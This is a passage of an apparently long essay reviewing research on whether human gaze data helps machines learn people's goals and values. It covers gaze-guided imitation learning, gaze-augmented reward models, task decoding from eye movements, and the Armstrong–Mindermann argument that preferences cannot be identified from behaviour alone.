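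*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested an early version of this approach on 20 Atari games. It added a penalty meant to apply only when a network neglected places where the player had looked. With 15 minutes of recorded play per game, the penalty raised scores by an average of 95% over plain imitation. *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Bera, Goecks and colleagues, 2021) instead trained a simulated drone to predict its pilot's gaze and actions. This drone found its target more often than one trained on actions alone.

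The size of the early gains may depend on the recordings. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested Saran and colleagues' penalty on new recordings of 15 games, it raised scores by only 1.4%. They had made new recordings because plain imitation did badly on the older ones, perhaps because the players were not very good. A large percentage gain is easier to achieve from a low starting score.

### What GABRIL assumes about experts

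Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that an expert's gaze does not change when misleading features change. For example, a driver would look at the same places whether or not the dashboard light was on. They prove that misleading features cannot affect the network's actions if this assumption holds and everything the network uses to choose an action can be recovered from the gaze map.

They doubt that either condition holds in practice. Even an expert driver gets distracted and may well glance at the dashboard. The other condition would make the network useless, because a gaze map shows that the driver looked at the traffic light but not whether it was red. A useful network has to keep more information than the map contains, so the proof doesn't apply and the case for the method depends on experiments.

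People played 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers trained networks on the ordinary games and on a version that displayed the player's previous action on the screen. Players often repeat an action, so this marker works like the dashboard light. The table shows the average gain in score over plain imitation. OREO, one of the other methods tested, uses no human gaze and hides whole objects at random during training, so the network can't depend too much on any one of them.

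| Method | Ordinary games | Games with the action marker |
|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO (no gaze) | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| OREO and GABRIL together | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Penalty designed by Saran and colleagues | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The 179% figure in the paper's abstract compares GABRIL's gain with the gains of other methods, and is not an increase in scores. In the ordinary games, randomly hiding objects helped as much as human gaze did. Gaze helped much more when there was a misleading marker, as the theory predicts, but it did not remove the confusion. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL scored lower with the marker than plain imitation scored without it.

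The marker is also an easy case. Banayeeanzade and colleagues appear to have added it to the recordings afterwards, so the players could not have looked at it and the assumption about their gaze was bound to hold, whereas a driver can see a real dashboard light. In a driving simulator, where people could look at anything on the screen, GABRIL improved driving scores by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. This evidence is weaker because the researchers trained only one network per method, and chance variation in training can produce a difference of that size.

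### Robots that handle real objects

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test on real robots. Twenty people operated a two-armed robot while watching its camera feed on a screen with an eye tracker, producing 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. The researchers trained vision-language-action models with and without a penalty for attending to different places from the operator.

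Gaze training raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6% across 18 tasks, with 100 attempts at each. It helped on every task, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points for hammering a nail to 25 for putting a cup on a plate.

Half the attempts used familiar scenes, and half changed the scene by moving objects, altering their appearance or adding distractors. Success fell by about 16 points in the changed scenes, from 55.8% to 40.3% without gaze training and from 66.8% to 50.3% with it. Gaze training seems to have made the robot better at finding small objects and handles in any scene. If it had worked mainly by stopping the robot from relying on misleading features, success should have fallen less with gaze training than without it.

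Pani and colleagues also varied the coefficient λ and the places they trained the model to attend to, using six of the tasks.

| Training target for the model's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Operator's gaze, λ = 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Operator's gaze, λ = 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Operator's gaze, λ = 10 | 38.0% |
| Gaze predicted by a separate program | 67.2% |
| Centre of the picture | 55.5% |
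| All parts of the picture equally | 49.5% |

Training on human gaze helped only when it was given a very small weight. A coefficient of 0.001 improved performance, 0.01 removed the benefit, and 10 made the robot much worse than one with no gaze training. The result for 0.001 comes from the same attempts as the main results, so choosing the best coefficient may have inflated the gain. But on the 12 tasks that were not part of this comparison, the gain still averaged nearly 9 points.

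In the comparison of targets, concentrating the model's attention on the centre of the picture did not help, which shows that the content of the gaze matters. But a program that predicts where people tend to look, without access to the operators' eye movements, provided more than half of the benefit. In a simulated test, gaze from people who only watched demonstrations on a screen still raised success from 57.9% to 69.6%. Most of the useful information therefore doesn't seem to depend on recording the person pursuing the goal.

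### How the equipment changes where people look

People teaching a robot may not look where they would when doing the task by hand. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, had people pick up a fork or spoon and put it in a cup or on a knife rest. Some did this with their own hands, a hand-held robot gripper, a robot arm that they moved directly, and a "leader-follower" system, in which the person moves one arm and a second arm copies it at a distance.

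With the leader-follower system, people looked less at the fork or the cup and more at the gripper. They couldn't feel what the distant gripper was doing, so they probably had to watch it. Asking them to look at the objects helped with every device. People also looked more towards their own hands when the headset showed the scene from above than when it showed the scene from their own position.

To test whether this affects learning, the researchers trained several robot policies on the same recorded actions. They used gaze data from each device to predict which part of each image mattered, and partly covered the rest with a pattern during training. Each figure in the table comes from 16 attempts.

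| Source of the gaze | Picked up the fork | Put it in the cup | Picked it up, with distractors | Put it in the cup, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 44% | 94% | 19% | 38% |
| Own hands | 75% | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75% | 31% | 75% | 19% |
| Arm moved directly | 38% | 63% | 31% | 50% |
| Leader-follower | 0% | 19% | 0% | 19% |

With so few attempts, the difference between 75% and 44% could easily be chance, but the failures with leader-follower gaze are too consistent to be chance. The robot already gets its gripper's position from sensors in its joints, so training it to attend to the gripper adds little. Ishida and colleagues also suggest that gaze divided among several things is harder to predict. If so, the robot may often have learned from the wrong part of the image.

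The operators in *GazeAct* also controlled a robot at a distance, yet their gaze helped, probably because Pani and colleagues used a very small penalty and left the images intact, whereas Ishida's method obscured whatever people had not looked at. The people in Ishida's study had the same goal with every device but looked at different things with each one, so their gaze reflected how hard the device was to control as well as their goal.

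### Copying every look

People also look at things because their memory is limited or their eyes wander, and a machine may gain nothing from copying this. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of people reading charts, counting objects or searching crowded pictures, over 7,109 trials. A large vision-language model then wrote reasoning for each question, with every step tied to a point in the picture. The researchers trained a smaller model on this reasoning and varied how closely it had to follow the human gaze.

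When the reasoning had to include a step for every place the person looked, the smaller model answered 55.9% of new questions correctly. It scored 55.8% when the gaze recordings were shuffled so that they belonged to the wrong pictures. Treating the gaze only as a suggestion gave 65.3%, slightly more than the 64.2% from reasoning written without any gaze. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the versions with suggested gaze and with no gaze both scored 68.8%.

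Training with gaze had one lasting benefit. The model trained with gaze as a suggestion pointed to the right part of the picture in 84% of its reasoning steps, compared with 80% for the model trained without gaze. But rewarding correct answers also moved the second model's points closer to where people had looked, even though its training never involved human gaze. This would make sense if people mostly look where the answer is, so that a model with enough practice finds the same places by itself.

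### Gaze in reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between two responses and then scores new ones. If where readers look shows what they value in a response, adding gaze data should make these scores more accurate.

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) reported accuracy gains of more than 10% from adding gaze data to a reward model. The data came from a separate program that predicted how long a typical reader would look at each word, not from recordings of the people whose choices trained the reward model. The program used only text that the reward model already had. Its predictions may help by passing on general knowledge about how people read, but they can't reveal what a particular person wanted from a response.

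In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) refined this method by spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, since people take in more than the word they are looking at. Accuracy on one set of conversations rose from 69.2% to 74.8%. Both versions used predicted gaze, so the comparison doesn't show how much gaze itself contributes.

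How people read gives some evidence of their preferences. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read preferred and rejected responses differently. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded people's mouse movements and, with ordinary webcams, their gaze while they questioned chatbots. Reward models given only the text predicted which of two responses a person preferred about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Adding gaze raised this to 61%, adding mouse movements to 63%, and adding both to 64%. People tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read more of it.

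When the researchers used these predictions to train other language models, adding gaze didn't help. On a ten-point scale, responses improved by 0.12 with predictions from text alone, 0.11 with gaze added, 0.35 with mouse movements added and 0.19 with both. Webcam gaze is imprecise, so more precise eye trackers might help. Even then, the time a reader spends on a response is evidence that they liked it but doesn't show why.

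### Networks that model their own attention

None of these methods gives a machine any understanding of attention. Michael Graziano's attention schema theory suggests what might be missing. It holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which people also use to understand what others are attending to. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) reports preliminary evidence that artificial agents coordinate better with such a model.

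Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested the idea more directly in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained networks to classify pictures of things such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some of the networks also had to predict their own attention weights, which gave them an attention schema. Each network then learned to judge whether a record of another network's attention was genuine or scrambled, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

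| | Judge has a schema | Judge has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Other network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Other network has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema helped a network judge others, but it did much more to make the network itself easier for others to judge. Part of this larger effect may come from how Farrell and colleagues recorded the schema networks' attention. They saved it after a step that switches off some of the weights, which may have left a pattern that was easier to recognise.

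The result gives some support to Meltzoff's "like me" idea, because a network that had learned about its own attention was better at recognising attention in others. It's less promising for inferring human intentions. The judge's schema added less than two points when the other network had no schema, and human attention differs from the judge's far more than that network's attention did. The judges also only classified whether the attention was real, and didn't have to infer what the other network was using it for.

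### Relevant features or the demonstrator's goal

The gains in these experiments come mainly from selecting relevant features better. The robots in *GazeAct* were already given the goal, because the instruction named it and the recorded actions achieved it. Gaze from people who were only watching also helped, as did predicted gaze. If the benefit came from learning what the demonstrator wanted, neither kind of gaze should have helped so much.

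A defender of the rich view could reply that relevance depends on the goal. A traffic light matters to someone who wants to drive safely, while the car's paintwork matters to someone who wants to sell it. A network that has learned to use the traffic light has learned something about why the driver braked, but only what the action depends on. It could learn this without representing what braking is for, or that the driver would take another route to the same destination if the road were closed.

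A test could distinguish learning what people look at from learning why they look by changing the layout so that the same goal requires looking somewhere else. Suppose people making tea in the training examples always lift the kettle's lid and look inside to check for water. The test uses a kettle with a window in its side, so a person checking for water would look at the window instead. A robot that has learned only that the inside of the kettle matters will keep attending to the lid, while one that has learned that people are checking for water could use the window. The changed scenes in *GazeAct* don't test this, because the robot still had to find the same cup and plate after they had moved.

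The experiment would need three versions of the same model: one trained on people's gaze, one on boxes drawn around the objects they looked at, and one on neither. A large model may know from text that kettles have windows, so if all three versions succeeded with the new kettle, that would be little evidence that gaze training helped. Only if the gaze-trained version outperformed both others would the result suggest that it had learned something about purpose from how people look at things.

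## How much of a person's purpose can be read from their gaze

The Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus provided the classic evidence that people's purposes affect where they look. He showed one person the same painting of a family seven times, for three minutes each, with a different instruction each time. The viewer looked mainly at the faces when judging the people's ages, but looked around at the objects in the room when judging how well off the family was. Yarbus's book appeared in English in 1967, and other researchers have since found similar effects in larger groups. *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* describes a replication by DeAngelus and Pelz with 17 observers.

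A machine inferring a person's purpose has to work backward from gaze to instruction, which can fail even if Yarbus was right. Suppose people judging ages spend an average of 60% of their time on faces and people judging wealth spend 45%, but individuals in both groups range from 30% to 75%. With enough people, the difference between the averages is clear, but a viewer who spent 52% of the time on faces could have been doing either task.

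### Recovering the task from eye movements

In 2012, Greene, Liu and Wolfe tested whether a person's task can be identified from their eye movements. People looked at photographs for ten seconds each while memorising them, working out which decade they came from, judging the wealth of the people in them, or answering another question about those people. The researchers summarised each recording with statistics such as the number of fixations (the pauses in which the eye takes in detail), their average length and how much of the picture they covered. A classifier using these statistics identified the task 25.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could still identify the photograph and the viewer, so the recordings did contain information.

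Other researchers then did better with the same recordings, including Borji and Itti in *Defending Yarbus* (2014); Kanan, Ray and colleagues in *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis* (2014); and Haji-Abolhassani and Clark. *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* (Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues, 2021) collected the results.

| Analysis of the 2012 recordings | What the classifier used | Accuracy (guessing: 25%) |
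|---|---|---|
| Greene, Liu and Wolfe | Summary statistics | 25.9% |
| Borji and Itti | Summary statistics, the first five fixations and a map of where fixations fell | 34.1% |
| Kanan and colleagues | Number and length of fixations | 37.9% |
| Haji-Abolhassani and Clark | Clusters of fixations and how they followed one another | 59.6% |

Borji and Itti also gave Yarbus's seven instructions to 21 observers, using 15 scenes. Their classifier identified the instruction correctly 24.2% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Greene and colleagues had therefore missed information in the eye movements, but a classifier choosing among four tasks was still wrong about two-thirds of the time.

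Part of the difference comes from how researchers describe the eye movements. In Yarbus's demonstration, the viewer paused on different things, such as a face or a chair, and an average fixation length doesn't show where the pauses fell. More flexible algorithms also helped.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Coco and Keller identified which of three tasks a person was doing with 84% accuracy, against 33% for guessing, but the tasks were searching a picture, naming it and naming objects in it, which require quite different eye movements. When Cole and colleagues tried the same method on their own recordings, it did no better than chance. In *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements*, a classifier identified all four tasks well above chance, but some tasks used lines of text and others used photographs. Eyes move along text in a regular way, so the classifier may have detected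 what was on the screen rather than the task.

Cole and colleagues avoided this problem by having students search photographs for a small letter, memorise them or rate how pleasant they were. A neural network given the raw eye positions and pupil size identified the task correctly 53% of the time, and 54% when the researchers retrained it on a second group of students. Guessing would give 33%. The network misidentified memorising most often, confusing it with the other two tasks about equally.

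*Task Decoding based on Eye Movements using Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Sadhu, Pandev and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 82% accuracy on four tasks like those of Greene and colleagues. With the 320 real recordings alone, the five algorithms scored between 28% and 36%. The researchers reached 82% after adding 1,600 artificial recordings modelled on the real ones, and they appear to have tested on artificial recordings as well. If so, about five in every six test items were artificial, and the algorithm may have learned to recognise what the generator produces for each task.

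Real recordings can mislead too. Mozaffari and Nadi (2026), in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, examined a classifier that seemed to detect from programmers' gaze whether they had understood a piece of code. Using only how fixations spread over the screen, the classifier ranked a programmer who answered correctly above one who didn't 72% of the time. But the programmers read two programs with differently shaped code, and most wrong answers were about one of them. When the researchers shuffled the answers within each program, the classifier still scored 71% on average. Among people reading the same program, it could not distinguish those who answered correctly from those who didn't.

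Even when gaze is a good guide to the task, it may reveal little about the person's state of mind. In *Crouching Task, Hidden State* (2026), eye tracking raised a model's accuracy from 65% to 85% at identifying which of seven conditions people were in, but it added no detectable information about how they performed within a condition. Gaze can also identify the person more reliably than their purpose. In *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, a classifier identified the observer 31% of the time, where chance was 9%, but it could distinguish which of two judgements people were making about a vehicle for only 2 of 14 people.

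The original dispute is therefore largely settled in Yarbus's favour, since gaze does carry information about the task when the pictures are the same. How much it carries depends on how much gaze patterns differ between the tasks, so no single accuracy figure applies to all purposes.

### What people can tell from gaze alone

Greene and colleagues also asked people to name the viewer's task from fixations drawn on the photographs, and their guesses were no better than chance. Bahle, Mills and Dodd (2017), in *Human classifier*, ran a similar test with students, using recordings of people searching for a letter, memorising a scene or rating it. The students saw the gaze as dots, arrows or a moving spot, either on the original scene or on a black background.

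Students were best at recognising a search from dots on a black background, with 62% correct in the first experiment, but those recordings came from only one searcher. With four searchers in the second experiment, the figure was 47%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. They did worse when they could see the scene, at 35%, perhaps because the letter could be anywhere and the objects were only a distraction. Students who did well tended to answer "search" when there were many short fixations. They could recognise from this pattern that a person was searching, but not what the person was looking for.

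Bahle and colleagues also report that students recognised memorising above chance when they watched the spot move over the scene. In the second experiment, they answered "memorising" for 40% of the recordings in which the viewer was memorising the scene, but also for 38% of those in which the viewer was rating it, so they could hardly tell the two tasks apart. They never reliably recognised rating.

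People do better when the purpose is to find a particular kind of object. Bahle and colleagues describe an experiment by Zelinsky, Peng and Samaras in which participants saw the path of a searcher's gaze and judged whether the searcher had been looking for a teddy bear or a butterfly. Participants succeeded after being trained to consider the first object the searcher looked at and the one the searcher looked at longest.

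Recognising whether a look is meant to communicate is a different problem. Jording, Engemann and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Distinguishing Social From Private Intentions Through the Passive Observation of Gaze Cues*, using an animated face that looked towards the viewer or up to 12 degrees below, then glanced 5 to 18 degrees to one side. In the main experiment, 34 people watched every combination. In one block they said after each film whether "the person wanted to show me something", and in another whether "the person was interested in something".

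People were more likely to say the face wanted to show them something if it had first made eye contact and if its sideways glance was large. They were also more likely to say it was interested in something if the glance was large, but eye contact made no notable difference to this. An earlier online experiment with 392 people gave the same results for whether the face wanted to show them something.

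Eye contact therefore suggested an intention to communicate without ruling out private interest. Someone who wants to show another person a mug is usually interested in it too, so people could not separate the two intentions by gaze alone. Jording and colleagues suggest that people also use timing, other gestures and speech. Because the animated face had no intentions, the experiment shows which cues people rely on, but not how often they would be right about a real person.

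### Giving a model its user's gaze

*In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) introduces EgoGazeVQA, a benchmark that tests whether vision-language models understand a camera wearer's intentions better when they also receive the wearer's gaze. It has 1,757 multiple-choice questions about 913 short first-person videos, and more than half of the questions are about cooking. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%.

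A vision-language model wrote the questions. The researchers gave it nine frames from a video, with captions and the coordinates of the wearer's gaze in each frame, and told it to write three kinds of question:

- Spatial questions ask where something is relative to the wearer's gaze, such as a skillet when she pours egg into it.
- Temporal questions ask what she looked at before or after an action, such as putting down a knife.
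- Causal questions ask why she did something, such as shuffling cards.

Human annotators then checked the questions and removed those that were inaccurate, irrelevant or impossible to answer.

The researchers gave the tested models gaze data by writing the coordinates into the prompt, drawing a red circle on each frame, or adding a heatmap of the whole gaze path in which later looks were brighter. The table shows the accuracy of the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

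| Gaze information | Spatial | Temporal | Causal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 45.2% | 79.3% | 60.5% |
| Coordinates in the prompt | 60.0% | 50.7% | 84.2% | 65.0% |
| Red circles | 59.7% | 48.1% | 84.1% | 63.9% |
| Heatmap | 64.3% | 50.3% | 84.3% | 66.3% |
| People, with the gaze marked | 80.7% | 75.6% | 95.2% | 83.8% |

Among other models, the heatmap added about 6 points to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score and less than 2 to GPT-4o mini's. All of these models are now old, and newer ones might score higher with or without gaze.

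Only the causal questions are about purposes. The spatial and temporal questions are about the gaze itself, so a model without gaze data has to guess where the wearer looked, and it is surprising that providing the data helped so little. The model answered most causal questions correctly without it, and Peng and colleagues think the detailed answer options made them easier to work out. One question is why the wearer interlocked her hands on the centre of a patient's chest, and the answer is that she was placing them properly for chest compressions. Anyone who knows first aid could probably choose that without seeing the video.

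Knowing only which object the wearer looked at might also be enough to answer some questions. Peng and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave simpler models only the area around the wearer's gaze, about a fifth of each frame. One of these models, CLIP, scored 21.8% with this fragment and 21.6% with the whole frame. But CLIP was barely better than guessing either way, so this result doesn't show what a stronger model could do with the same fragment. A more informative test would give Qwen2.5-VL-72B only the fragment, or only the name of the object.

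The correct answers are a bigger problem, because the model that wrote them used gaze to do so. Under its instructions, the correct answer to a causal question should require gaze to explain the action. Nobody asked the wearers why they had acted as they did. A model that receives gaze may therefore do better because it can reconstruct the question-writer's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was right about the wearer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B may have an advantage because it belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the questions.

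Some of the recorded purposes are doubtful. One question asks why the wearer used an Allen wrench to loosen an axle nut after trying by hand and with a regular wrench. The answer printed in the paper is that a nearby bicycle distracted the wearer, which sounds like one of the wrong options. The annotators evidently did not catch every error in their checks.

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 500 of the questions and tested it without gaze data on videos from other collections. Its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 69.5%, slightly above what the 72-billion-parameter model achieved on those collections with real gaze. On spatial questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 68%. A good score therefore did not require recorded gaze. The smaller model may have learned to estimate where wearers look from the video, but it may also have learned how the correct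 options tend to be worded.

The heatmap of real gaze was still useful because it showed where this particular person had looked. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B guessed the wearer's gaze and was given a heatmap of its own guesses, it averaged 61.5%, only a point better than with no gaze at all. To test whether real gaze helps a model understand the wearer's purpose, researchers need to know that purpose independently of her gaze.

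### One placement with two possible purposes

In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) knew their participants' purposes because they had assigned them. People wearing eye trackers showed a robot where to put a ladle on a table. The researchers told them to put it either to the right of a yellow bowl or to the left of a red plate. The bowl and plate stood side by side, so both instructions led to the same spot. If somebody then moved the plate, a robot couldn't determine from the placement alone where the ladle should go.

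The teachers looked longer at the bowl than at the plate when the instruction mentioned the bowl, and longer at the plate when it mentioned the plate. This difference was statistically reliable when they placed the ladle with their own hands and when people new to robots demonstrated by moving the robot's arm, but not when experienced users moved the arm.

The researchers then combined gaze with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works out a reward function (a score for how good each outcome is) from someone's actions. In their version:

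P(R | D, G) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R | G)

R is a possible reward function, D is the teacher's demonstrations and G is her gaze. P(D | R) is how likely her actions would be if R were what she wanted, as in inverse planning. P(R | G) is the starting probability of R given her gaze, before the robot considers her actions.

The method penalises any reward function in which an object the teacher looked at longer matters less than one she looked at more briefly. The penalty is the longer looking time divided by the shorter. If she looked at the bowl for three seconds and the plate for one, a reward function that depends more on the plate gets a penalty of 3, and one that depends more on the bowl gets none. The paper's formula gives zero or a negative number, so it can't be a probability. If it is the logarithm of a probability, the penalty makes the reward function that depends more on the plate about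 20 times less likely to begin with.

The researchers tested the robot on 100 simulated layouts with the bowl and plate in new positions. They measured how much worse its placement was than the best one under the teacher's real instruction. After five demonstrations by hand, using gaze reduced this loss by 93% for the bowl (from 0.678 to 0.046) and by 42% for the plate (from 0.036 to 0.021). The paper's headline improvement of 67% is the average of these two percentages.

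Without gaze, the robot seems to have assumed both instructions were about the plate, which was right half the time. After a single demonstration with the robot's arm, it had the opposite tendency and did badly on the plate. Such errors are expected from a system that has to pick one of two explanations for identical actions.

This is some of the clearest evidence that gaze can reveal a purpose that the action itself does not, though the setup was favourable. The designers had decided in advance that the reward depended on positions relative to objects on the table, and that longer looks indicated more important objects. The teachers had also just heard the name of the bowl or the plate, which may have drawn their eyes to it. Someone who chose the spot herself might reveal her reason less clearly.

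### The next object and the longer purpose

Gaze is most informative when people are using their hands, because they need to see an object to pick it up or pour into it. Saran and colleagues cite research showing that the eyes move ahead of the hand, and that people making tea or sandwiches look at very little that is irrelevant to the task. In their own study, when people poured pasta from cups into bowls with their own hands, their fixations matched the object they were reaching for, grasping or pouring into at least 70% of the time, and at least 75% for people experienced with robots.

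A robot can use gaze to respond before a person's hand reaches its target. Saran and colleagues describe a system by Ravichandar, Kumar and Dani that uses gaze to estimate where a reach will end, so it can recognise the intended target early. Gaze may add less when a camera already shows what the hands are doing. In the pouring task, adding gaze to first-person video raised one network's accuracy at identifying the current step only slightly, from 87.0% to 87.6%, but raised another's from 82.4% to 88.9%.

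Predicting a request is harder than predicting a reach. If the woman at the table is clearly about to ask for something, a long look at the mug makes it more likely that she will ask for the mug. But she may also look at it because it is in her way, or because she is about to get it herself. To avoid giving unwanted help, a robot needs other evidence, such as whether she can reach the mug and whether she has tried to catch someone's eye.

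Gaze is a poor guide to purposes that don't require looking at anything in particular, such as memorising a scene or deciding how pleasant it is. It also can't separate two purposes that require looking at the same things, such as making tea and making instant coffee. In the ladle experiment, the teacher's gaze showed that she was placing the ladle in relation to the bowl, but it could not have shown whether she wanted it there to serve the pasta or just to keep it off the tablecloth.

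## Whether reading attention gives a machine people's goals and values

A machine that always identified correctly where people look could infer some of their goals, but their values would be harder to infer. If a woman at a table looked at a mug and then a kettle, a machine with a good model of kitchens could infer that she was probably making tea. She may also think it wrong to waste water, and want her son to grow up kind. Values like these influence what she does for years, but nothing on the table corresponds to them, so her gaze wouldn't reveal them.

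### What people look at and what they care about

People look at things they fear as well as things they want. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, describes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) how the sight of a scuttling spider triggers a reflex that turns the eyes, head and body towards it. Someone staring at a spider usually wants it gone. The robot that learned where to put a ladle treated longer looks as a sign that an object mattered more, but an object can also matter to someone because they want to avoid it. A frown or a step backwards would help show whether the person wants the object or wants to avoid it.

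People also sometimes avoid looking at things they want. A guest who would like the last slice of cake may deliberately not look at it, and a machine that treats looking as a sign of wanting would infer that she isn't interested.

Even when people look freely, their attention can go against their values. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik admits that she had to turn off the internet to finish her column on time. She would rather write, and scrolling makes her miserable, but she finds it irresistible. An eye tracker would have recorded a keen interest in scrolling. She cites the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, who argues that social media algorithms already do harm by maximising engagement, since outrage holds people's attention better than calm analysis. Better gaze data would help such an algorithm keep people looking, but wouldn't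 show whether they were glad to have looked.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Someone who scrolls all morning may want to scroll, or she may want to write and lack the willpower. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't decide between explanations like these. They divide the source of a person's behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which is her way of turning wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

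p(R) = π

Even if an observer knew a person's policy π perfectly, so that watching her for longer would not help, any reward function could still be paired with some planner that turns it into π. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π.

Suppose the woman makes tea every afternoon and sometimes switches on the kettle when it is empty. Each row of the table fits everything she does.

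| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Tea | Sensibly, except that she sometimes forgets to check the water |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore what she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment, including switching on an empty kettle | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does at each moment | By always choosing what she wants least |
| To avoid tea | As in the first row, but aiming at the opposite of what she wants |

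Armstrong and Mindermann find that simplicity doesn't favour the first row, though most people would dismiss the other rows as needlessly strange. The usual way to make that judgement precise is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

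Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all her behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long. Any explanation that fits her behaviour can also reproduce it if we add a short program that applies the planner to the reward function. If that program takes 100 bits, the explanation must be at least 999,900 bits long. A programmer could write the second, third or fourth row by adding a few lines to the program for her behaviour. If these lines also take 100 bits, each of those rows needs at most 1,000,100 bits, so the first row can be at most 200 bits shorter. The last row only adds two minus signs to the first, so choosing the simpler explanation barely helps us tell whether she wants tea or wants to avoid it.

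Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the correct explanation is much longer than the strange ones, because it would have to specify every human bias exactly. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the explanation would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, a machine designed to favor simple explanations will favor wrong ones over the correct one. The argument depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the correct explanation was very short, but they would already need to know that explanation to do so.

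Mistakes of this kind could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever a machine does in this state of ignorance, it can't rule out a reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

Machines may still be able to learn what people want. People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Inverse planning uses one of these assumptions, that people tend to choose what serves their goals. This excludes the rows in which the woman ignores or opposes her own wants. It doesn't exclude the third row, in which all her mistakes are deliberate, and the same reasoning would imply that Gopnik wanted to scroll.

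A language model might acquire the shared assumptions from what people have written about each other's wants and mistakes. Its designers would still have to decide to treat those judgements as correct, and the judgements aren't always stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

### What gaze adds

Eye movements are behaviour too, so adding them to the policy doesn't avoid the problem. We can extend every row of the table to include them. In the third row, for instance, the woman would also want to look at the kettle at exactly the moments when she does.

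The best reply is that gaze also gives evidence of how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss gaze, but one of their examples shows how this could work. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She can call, and the better hand wins the money, or she can fold and let Bob have it. She may want the money, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big. She may also judge her chances from the cards, which suggest she will win, or from Bob's confidence, which suggests she will lose.

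| | Judges by the cards | Judges by Bob's manner |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

Alice's call in a poker game against Bob fits two opposite goals. She may want the money and be judging the hand by the cards, or she may have the opposite goal and be judging it by Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer who could read the algorithm Alice used would know which goal she had. Her gaze might be a partial substitute. Suppose she would look mainly at the cards 80% of the time if she were judging by them, and 20% of the time if she were judging by Bob. If both explanations seemed equally likely at first, seeing her study the cards would raise the probability that she wants the money from 50% to 80%.

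Gaze could help separate mistakes from wants in the same way. If the woman switches on an empty kettle without looking inside, she probably didn't know it was empty. If she looked inside first, she may have had some other purpose, such as testing whether the kettle switches itself off.

This reply assumes that people think about what they look at, which isn't always true. Byrnes notes that someone can picture Taylor Swift's new dress while looking at a swamp. Alice could stare at her cards while thinking about Bob's voice, or look at them for show because she knows he is watching her eyes. Armstrong and Mindermann set a similar condition for reading her algorithm, that a variable labelled as an estimate from the cards must really be one.

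The reply also assumes that people try to get what they want. Otherwise, Alice might want Bob to win, study the cards, conclude that she will win, and call because she always acts against her own wishes. No amount of gaze data could rule this out, but it is absurd, and a machine could reasonably start by assuming it is false. Gaze would then be useful evidence about what people knew when they acted, but it would help much less when people know the facts and still act against their values. Gopnik, for example, knew that her column was due, and her eyes would have been on the screen either way.

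### Knowing a goal and acting for it

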